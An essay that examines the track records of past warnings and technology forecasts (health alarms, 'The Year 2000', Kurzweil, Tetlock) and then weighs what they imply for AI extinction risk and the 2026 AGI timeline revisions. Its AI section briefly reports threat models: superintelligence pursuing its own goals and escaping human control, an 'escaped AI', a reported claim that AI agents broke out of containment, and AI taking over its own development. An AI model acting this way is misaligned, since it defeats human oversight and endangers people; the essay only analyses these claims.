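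The scoring rules also have to be set beforehand, or a sympathetic judge can call a miss "premature" and a hostile one can call a near miss a failure. A scorable forecast has a probability, a deadline and a threshold. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a 15 percent chance that a war between North and South Korea will kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how that project, a large forecasting tournament, scored participants with the Brier score, the mean squared error of their probabilities. Users who care most about disasters can give extreme outcomes extra weight, as long as they fix the weights in advance and apply them to false alarms too.

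Finally, each forecast needs a benchmark. In the invented example, someone who knows only that a tenth of warnings come true, and gives every warning 10 percent, has a Brier score of 0.09. Someone with the full table who gives 21 percent to warnings with a quantified mechanism and 3 percent to the rest scores about 0.083, a skill of 0.08, so the mechanism helps only slightly. A reader who trusts the book of vindicated warnings and gives 80 percent instead of 21 scores about 0.21, a skill of roughly −1.4. This reader would have done far better to ignore the mechanism and use the base rate.

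## What surveys of many past forecasts found

Real lists of past warnings are smaller and messier than the invented list of 100. One of the best contains 31 health alarms about technologies, including birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests and the sweetener cyclamate. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined these alarms, which he took from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Expert opinion on many of them changed after Lawless published his book in 1977, so Lawless could hardly have chosen them for how they turned out.

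### Health and environmental alarms

Mazur judged 18 of the 31 alarms valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review in the magazine Resources, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. By that count 58 percent were valid, but with so few cases the margin of error runs from about 40 to 75 percent. The list includes only alarms that became public controversies, not warnings that everyone accepted at once or that nobody noticed, so 58 percent isn't a base rate for warnings in general.

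Mazur then looked for early signs that separated the true alarms from the false ones. Alarms were more often true when the first news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone rather than amid news of other health threats. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as those that journalists treated routinely.

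Both of Mazur's signs would have counted against the most famous warning on his list, Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her book came out shortly after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Her warning is also hard to score as one case, because it covered both cancer in people and harm to wildlife, and either claim could be true without the other. Mazur derived his signs from the same 31 cases that support them, so they have not passed a test on other cases.

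In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner studied only alleged false alarms. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone claimed that fears about a product or activity had been unfounded or had led to needless regulation. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's. Hansen and Tickner then compared each claim with reviews by scientific bodies.

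The reviewers confirmed only four of the 88 supposed false alarms. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, they considered the evidence too uncertain to decide. In the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or removing one risk would have created another.

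The figure of four depends heavily on the definition. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the feared risk did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but Hansen and Tickner excluded it because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. This exclusion makes sense for measuring how often regulators overreact, but not how often warnings are false.

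They also concluded that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers. Their sample can't support this, because it gives the share of complaints about false alarms that were justified, not the share of warnings that were false. The ignored dangers they had in mind came mostly from a series of case studies chosen because early warnings had gone unheeded, which is selection on the outcome.

One of the four confirmed false alarms relied mainly on the outside view. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the strain that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. American health officials reasoned mostly from past epidemics. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, although the next one would then have been due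 in 1979, not the following winter. The government set out to vaccinate all 200 million Americans and reached 40 million. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

Three epidemics are a very small reference class, but the decision may still have been reasonable. The programme's budget was $135 million, and the 1968 epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, a 7 percent chance of an epidemic would have justified the expense, ignoring side effects. The stronger criticism is that officials never openly discussed one adviser's cheaper suggestion, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

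### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate every item on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the ratings as 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong and 5 for absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

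About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The pass mark was strict enough that a forecast could fail even when six of the eight judges thought it had come true. If those six gave it a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed.

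Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with about 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. If they gave each forecast a 90 percent chance and 45 percent came true, their mean squared error was 0.45. Giving every forecast a 50 percent chance would have produced an error of 0.25.

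About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included medicine, defence, aerospace and materials. Albright asked whether steady trends such as Moore's law had made computing more predictable. They may have, but Kahn and Wiener were writing only two years after Gordon Moore first described the trend, so they had little record to extend. The computing forecasts may instead have been easier. Many businesses already used computers in 1967, so it was fairly safe to predict that more would. Nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely the 100 innovations were, so there is no benchmark for telling the two explanations apart.

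### Whether and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, using forecasts from many different sources. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

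Events forecast by consulting experts eventually happened more often than events forecast by any other method. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This fits the earlier cases in which forecasters got the direction right and the date wrong. Events came later than forecast about as often as they came earlier. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, but the data were not enough to explain why.

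It is less clear that the method caused the difference. Forecasters can use quantitative methods only where someone has collected data, and the quantities people collect data on may be easier to predict by any method. Experts may also have done well at predicting whether events would happen because they chose safe ones. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to test experts and quantitative methods on the same questions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found very few studies designed well enough to identify what had caused better accuracy.

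Fye and colleagues also concluded that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser was not convinced by their model of random guessing. Someone guessing between two listed answers has a 50 percent chance of being right, but there is no obvious way to set such a figure for an open-ended claim about what engineers will invent.

Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to check. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but whether that came true depends on how many days ahead and how much skill count as reliable. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 can be compared with the actual figure. Muehlhauser also found that even the best-known long-range studies had apparently never been checked by the people who produced or paid for them.

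### How scoring rules change the verdict

Scorers have disagreed most about individual futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts, including his own about AI, deserved attention. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are commonly called the "Big Three", not because of how their predictions had turned out. The research group Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored them with help from contractors.

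The table uses Karnofsky's counts from *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last three columns show the share of predictions that were right under three ways of treating ambiguous results and near misses.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Left out | Counted as half right | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 45% | 35% |
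| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 34% | 28% |

Karnofsky left the unclear cases out and called the overall record "fine". He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on telephone screens. Asimov also expected cars to hover a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, was a little less positive about the same results, saying the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

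How scorers treat near misses changes each writer's figure by at most about 11 percentage points. Their decisions about what counts as a prediction and how literally to read it make a much larger difference. In one passage that Arb's scorers marked "unambiguously right", the writer only asked whether computers might make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. A stricter scorer would have left it out. Most of the predictions also lacked a clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the writer's average horizon.

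The inventor Ray Kurzweil has put his own accuracy at 86 percent. A former Google engineer checked the list of predictions that a supporter had cited for that figure, and judged 4 of the 59 he could rate, or 7 percent, to be correct. He read each prediction literally. For example, Kurzweil had said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized computers came true, so he counted the prediction as false. A generous scorer would say that computers had become small and portable, as Kurzweil expected.

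*Assessing Kurzweil* also found the published ratings unsatisfactory and re-examined the predictions for 2009. According to Karnofsky, this assessment and a later one had people rate predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 as true, weakly true, weakly false or false. For 2009, the two true categories together received about as many ratings as the two false ones. For 2019, the false categories received almost three times as many ratings as the true ones, and "false" alone accounted for 52 percent of all ratings.

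Combining several people's ratings can also change the result. In the assessment for 2019, 12 percent of all individual ratings were "true". But when the ratings for each prediction are averaged, only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as "true", because a single doubter pulls the average away from the top of the scale. Averaging also leaves 32 predictions, or 30 percent, as "false", compared with 52 percent of individual ratings. The ratings from Albright's experts were also averaged, which is one reason why Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent and Asimov's 44 percent aren't comparable, although they are close.

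Computers can reduce the work of scoring forecasts but can't make the scores objective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to extract and score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles, with a rubric much like Arb's. The model found 15 predictions, including ten of Arb's 14, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher. On repeated runs it found between 12 and 17 predictions in the same article, so even the number of predictions is partly a matter of judgment.

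A hit rate also has to be judged against how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent in the engineer's review, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions. Kurzweil's few hits were also mostly safe predictions, such as the continued spread of hearing implants. Arb tried to account for difficulty by rating how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. Asimov was right on 10 of his 21 difficult predictions and Clarke on 14 of 24, but Heinlein on only 1 of 17. Hindsight bias may have led the raters to class some hits as easy, so the true hit rates for difficult predictions may be a little higher.

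The engineer concluded that accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth, while inaccurate ones applied a few big ideas to everything. This supports forecasting from a well-understood mechanism, but the comparison is weak. He took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and all of them did badly. He then added people he remembered as having done well, including Microsoft's early leaders. He also noted that Microsoft's later chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had equally good information and still said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

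### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions in advance and requiring probabilities. His paper with Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. In 1997 they also estimated the chance of 40 possible border changes and secessions.

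The table gives the mean squared errors of the probabilities. Specialists are people who worked on the topic in question, and generalists are the other participants, most of them well educated. The base-rate benchmark assigns every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Topic and years ahead | Share that changed | No-change forecast | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
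|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In forecasts of nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists' skill relative to the base rate was about 0.5 and generalists' was about 0.2. In forecasts of borders, both groups' skill was about 0.12. When the nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists, so their higher skill did not come from giving every country a high chance.

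Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the topics may differ because of the underlying science. Engineers know how to build a bomb, but political scientists have no comparable explanation of why borders change. One specialist's reasoning from 1997 has the form of a mechanism-based forecast. The specialist argued that many states could build the bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them, that sanctions would not restrain India or Pakistan, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast.

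This is encouraging, but the evidence rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan and North Korea each count twice because they appeared in both years' questions. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters had to answer on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues proposed the explanation about better-defined science after seeing the results, and they had only two topics to compare.

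Specialists gave higher probabilities than generalists to the countries that went nuclear (72 percent on average at 25 years, against 52) and lower ones to those that didn't (9 percent against 13). This helps answer the objection that specialists gained their lead on easy cases such as Sweden or Brazil, which any newspaper reader could have ruled out. It is a better answer than the one Tetlock and colleagues give, which is that the lead remains if one scores only the three countries that did go nuclear. Scoring only those countries is a poor test by itself because it rewards high probabilities, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

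In the forecasts of nuclear war, whether specialists or generalists scored better depended on a single outcome. In 1997 the specialists gave an average probability of 5 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if someone had used one by 2007, the specialists would have had the larger error, 0.85 against 0.73.

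### What the surveys tested

No survey sorted its forecasts by how well researchers had measured the mechanism, so the evidence on whether measurement mattered is indirect at best. The surveys also didn't test whether forecasters had left out an important feedback.

The evidence for short horizons is more consistent, but larger errors don't always mean less skill. The nuclear specialists' errors were smallest at five years, but their skill was highest at ten. Only one of the 42 cases changed at the five-year horizon, so the benchmark there was almost as hard to beat as a perfect forecast.

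Forecasts based on numerical trends did well in the survey by Fye and colleagues, as they did for the costs of energy technologies, but forecasters still have to measure the trends correctly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, and he expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within a decade. The actual rise in the United States was about 0.2 years per year.

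Surveys differ on whether government sources are less reliable. Mazur found that alarms from government officials were true less often than those from research institutions, while Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in government documents did about as well as others. Both results could be right, because a health official raising an alarm and a ministry planning its research have different motives.

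| Survey | Measured mechanism | Short horizon | Numerical trend | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur, 31 health alarms | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Research institutions right more often than officials or campaigners |
| Hansen and Tickner, 88 alleged false alarms | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Albright, 100 forecasts from 1967 | Not tested | Not tested | Indirect: about 80% right in computing, 50% or less elsewhere | Not tested |
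| Fye and colleagues, technology forecasts | Not tested | More accurate | Quantitative methods more accurate, especially on dates | Government documents about as accurate as others |
| Leech, three science-fiction writers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Assessing Kurzweil* and its follow-up | Not tested | More accurate at 10 years than at 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear weapons and borders | Indirect: specialists ahead only where the science was better defined | Smaller errors, but not always more skill | Not tested | Specialists better on nuclear weapons, no better on borders |

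## What AI risk proponents and sceptics take from the same episodes

None of these surveys set out to measure how often people are right when they warn that a technology will end civilisation, so both sides of the argument over AI rely on famous cases instead. Sceptics cite predicted famines and collapses that never happened, while people who fear AI cite experts who dismissed the idea of releasing nuclear energy shortly before others did it.

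AI risk proponents and sceptics disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Proponents warn that such a system would pursue its own goals, that people would lose control of it, and that it might kill everyone.

### The case from failed warnings

Sceptics argue that people should discount warnings about AI because these warnings resemble past predictions of technological doom that failed.

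Ben Landau-Taylor made a careful version of the sceptical argument in Palladium in April 2026. His history covers about eight fears that were widespread among the Western public after the First World War: ever deadlier weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He argues that each time, thinkers began with something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, and that they were usually right about this. Some of them then went from saying that disaster was possible in principle to saying that it would happen soon, on far weaker grounds, and activists and journalists dropped the caveats. He thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened within 20 or 30 years.

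James Lewis takes a harder line in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls the threat nonsense, the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He cites a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and says Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction wasn't far off. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war posed a real threat to human existence, so by his own account people were right to fear at least one technology.

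Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears of new inventions, has compared Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich. Both men warned of mass death and wanted drastic government action to prevent it. The comparison is weaker on dates, because Ehrlich named a decade and was wrong, while Yudkowsky deliberately names no year. He therefore avoids Ehrlich's kind of failure, but a year that passes without mass death also can't count as evidence against his forecast.

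### What a list of failures can prove

Some sceptics use much weaker examples than famine. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Scott Alexander answered that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He argued that neither list can be used as evidence until someone shows whether people more often worry too much or too little, and he doubts that anyone has.

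How much a list of cases proves depends on how its author found them. Suppose one reader thinks 10 percent of serious warnings come true and another thinks 60 percent do. If five warnings drawn at random all turn out false, that favours the first reader by about 58 to 1, because the chance of five failures is 0.9⁵ (59 percent) if the first reader is right and 0.4⁵ (1 percent) if the second is. Five failures that somebody went looking for favour neither reader, because anyone could find five at either rate.

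Landau-Taylor's list is better than most, because he tried to cover the fears that became popular and not only the silliest ones. Even so, it supports a smaller discount than many sceptics want. A standard formula for estimating a rate from a few trials, Laplace's rule of succession, is:

estimated chance next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Eight apocalypses were feared and none arrived, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of the ninth at 1 in 10, which is alarmingly high for the end of civilisation. If the trials are instead the roughly 3,000 centuries of our species' existence, the same rule gives about 0.03 percent per century. A sensible forecaster might not want to defend either figure, because the rule assumes that the trials are alike. Neither the eight fears nor the 3,000 centuries much resemble the arrival of machines more capable than people.

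Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that the list settles the matter. He writes that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy does grow over time. He concludes that people should demand an argument for doom that has no gaps. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires arguing about AI itself rather than about history.

### Warnings that came true in part, or that people acted on

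Some defenders of old warnings say the pessimists were often right. Kings feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people did organise in coffee houses before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Socrates complained that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now recite epic poems by heart.

Critics reply that this is cherry-picking too, and that these harms were tiny compared with extinction and came with large benefits. Both points seem right, but the difference in size also weakens the sceptics' own examples. If mild warnings that came true are no evidence about whether AI will wipe out humanity, neither are mild warnings that proved false. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, for example, has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian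 doctors did worry that the jolting of trains might cause "railway madness", but they feared violent passengers, not extinction.

A more relevant comparison would include only warnings of catastrophe that many experts supported. In *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", Will Petillo lists four such warnings. He considers the Malthusian food crisis a false alarm. He counts ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that people wholly or partly averted. He concludes that people should assume by default that the AI threat is real too.

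Petillo says these four cases were recalled from memory, and four cases chosen that way can't support a default. They omit nuclear winter, although prominent scientists promoted it and its forecast for Kuwait failed. Ozone loss and climate change threatened serious harm, but hardly human extinction. The claim that action averted disaster is strongest for ozone, because scientists had measured the loss over Antarctica and knew the chemistry that caused it. The claim is weaker for nuclear war, because nobody can observe a Cold War without treaties and deterrence. Y2K, another favourite example, helps proponents least, because places that made little effort to prepare had little trouble.

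One commenter on Petillo's argument drew a different lesson from the past, that machines usually break when people first run them at full power. By that reasoning, an escaped AI would probably break too, long before it defeated humanity. The commenter thought disaster was possible but asked how anybody could be 90 percent sure of it.

Experts are more worried about AI than they were about some false alarms. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, fearing that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, which built the collider, had a safety review that leading physicists endorsed. There is no similar consensus that superintelligence would be safe, and several of the best-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are worried. Their worry doesn't show that they are right, but because experts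 disagree about AI, sceptics can't treat the collider as a parallel case.

Sceptics also say that AI safety advocates raised false alarms about earlier models, but specific failed predictions are hard to find. The usual example is OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing its language model GPT-2. The company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Some campaigners did propose strict rules for models that now look harmless. Those proposals may have been bad policy, but people can propose precautions against a danger without predicting that it will occur.

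### No reference class and no tested theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to someone who doubts it. They don't rely on failed prophecies.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Car insurers do this well, since their estimates might vary by only about 20 percent depending on which drivers they count. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people could control it.

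Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and can estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have nothing comparable for AI. They use comparisons with the brain, such as those in Biological Anchors, to estimate when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

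That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another and could win money for succeeding. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their estimates, and their written reasons contained speculation instead of quantitative models.

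Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never goes below 1 percent. By their estimate, it would take about a trillion forecasts, scored by squared error, to show that a perfect forecaster was better. This is too pessimistic, because their calculation gives the two forecasters different events and scores every forecast, including the great majority on which this flaw makes no difference. Someone who checks only the 1 percent forecasts needs far fewer. If 300 such forecasts are accurate and the events are independent, the chance that none of the events happens is only about 5 percent. A person who keeps saying 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million will therefore be found out fairly soon. Nobody can check whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so the lack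 of similar cases is the stronger part of their argument.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued against Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unique and rare events can be useful for policy. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and so had a stake in the answer, as she disclosed. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made what may be the better objection, that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a confident claim about something they consider unpredictable. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, while people who fear AI put it on the companies building AI. I doubt that counting past forecasts could settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear a risk.

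Another reader argued that neither side can state a condition as clear as the one in an asteroid forecast, which is that nobody deflects the asteroid. A forecast for AI "if nobody works on safety" describes a world that won't exist, because companies need systems that do what their customers want. Forecasters therefore have to guess how much ordinary product development will reduce the danger, and different guesses could explain much of the spread in their estimates.

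### Rutherford, Szilard and the bomb

The computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to popularise the proponents' favourite episode, which gave its title to *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), his reply to other researchers' doubts. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which each neutron that transforms an atom releases more neutrons. In March 1939 he demonstrated the necessary reaction in uranium and went home believing that the world was "headed for grief".

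This is a fair reply to anyone who says superintelligence must be impossible because an authority says so. Alexander had liked the example but came to see that it has the same flaw as the coffee story. The reasoning is that perhaps AI is possible because something else an expert dismissed turned out to be possible, but experts also dismissed perpetual motion, and they were right. He thinks such a story makes people a little less certain at most, and few people claimed certainty to begin with.

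In 1933 Szilard had the right mechanism for a nuclear chain reaction, but he knew of no element that would sustain one and had no measurement to show that it would work in any real material. Scientists didn't discover that uranium could split until the end of 1938. The measurement came in 1939 and gave a much better reason to act. The first reactor ran in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, 12 years after Szilard's walk in London.

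Both AI risk proponents and sceptics could cite Szilard, but his later record seldom comes up. In 1950 he popularised the idea of "cobalt bombs" that would cover the Earth in long-lasting fallout. Nobody built one, so the warning was never tested, but Palladium reports that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe.

### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, used similar cases to argue that most people won't see a breakthrough coming. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly what people can across many fields.) In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was running one.

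Yudkowsky argued that "50 years" expresses a feeling of not knowing how to do something, and that this feeling is much the same whether the thing is two years away or 50. He didn't claim that the phrase really means two years, since people had also said it when flight was 50 years away. If experts say "decades" in both situations, their saying it should hardly change anyone's estimate. He concluded that people can rarely time a big development with confidence more than a year or two ahead, which counts against confident early dates as well as late ones.

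His examples have the same weakness as Russell's, because both technologies worked, and a single outcome can't discredit Fermi's 90 percent estimate. In the survey by Fye and colleagues, forecasters showed no general tendency to predict dates that were too late. AI researchers have believed more than once that they were close to general intelligence, before progress stalled and funding dried up.

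Yudkowsky had better evidence that experts' late forecasts for AI deserved little weight. In a survey of 352 researchers, one group gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked nearly the same question about every occupation, said 121 years. A reader pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for specific occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, if the researchers had a worked-out model of progress, their answers would not differ by 77 years because of the wording or order of the questions.

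Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reacted, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who stayed calm. Yudkowsky thought people would treat AI the same way, each waiting for a sign that everybody else accepted. He predicted no such sign would come, because people would be able to dispute any sign that appeared.

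In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists like him said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI has now done both. He complains that people keep denying they ever set such a test and then setting a new one.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial defence of the sceptics. He argued that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier to mechanise than they had thought. A sceptic could say the same about proving theorems. But this defence gets weaker with each AI success, and a sceptic who wants to use it should say in advance what AI won't be able to do. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and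 after a silence he got two hesitant answers.

### Early 2020

People who fear AI also often cite the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who extended the growth curve were alarmed weeks before most governments acted, while others expected life to go on as usual.

The people who forecast the spread of Covid-19 in early 2020 had a known cause, a horizon of a few weeks and new counts every day, advantages that most warnings about AI lack. People also chose this example after the forecasts had succeeded, and sceptics could respond with the American flu scare of 1976, when the feared pandemic did not occur. The Covid-19 forecasts therefore support extending measured trends in what AI can do, but they offer much less support for a forecast of extinction, because there are no comparable daily counts to extend.

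### How forecasts of capability changed in 2026

Predicting when AI will outperform people is different from predicting that it will harm them. Stanley Baldwin was right that bombers would wreck cities but wrong that civilisation would end. Someone could similarly be right about AI's abilities and wrong about its effects. Most of the dramatic forecast revisions of 2026 concern AI's abilities.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. Progress was then slower than in the scenario, but by July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had raised its estimate of the actual pace from 65 to about 75 percent of the scenario's. Daniel Kokotajlo also gave a median date for a narrower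 milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved that date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.7) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo,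 the boldest of them, had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their own model had failed, giving less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The group revised the forecast by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These results are not fully independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. By the same arithmetic, the low end implies that AI contributed a speed-up of only about 1.2.

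Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made a similar change three days later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions. But he argues that AI companies mostly need well-defined problems solved, since they care whether a training method works, not whether it deepens anyone's understanding.

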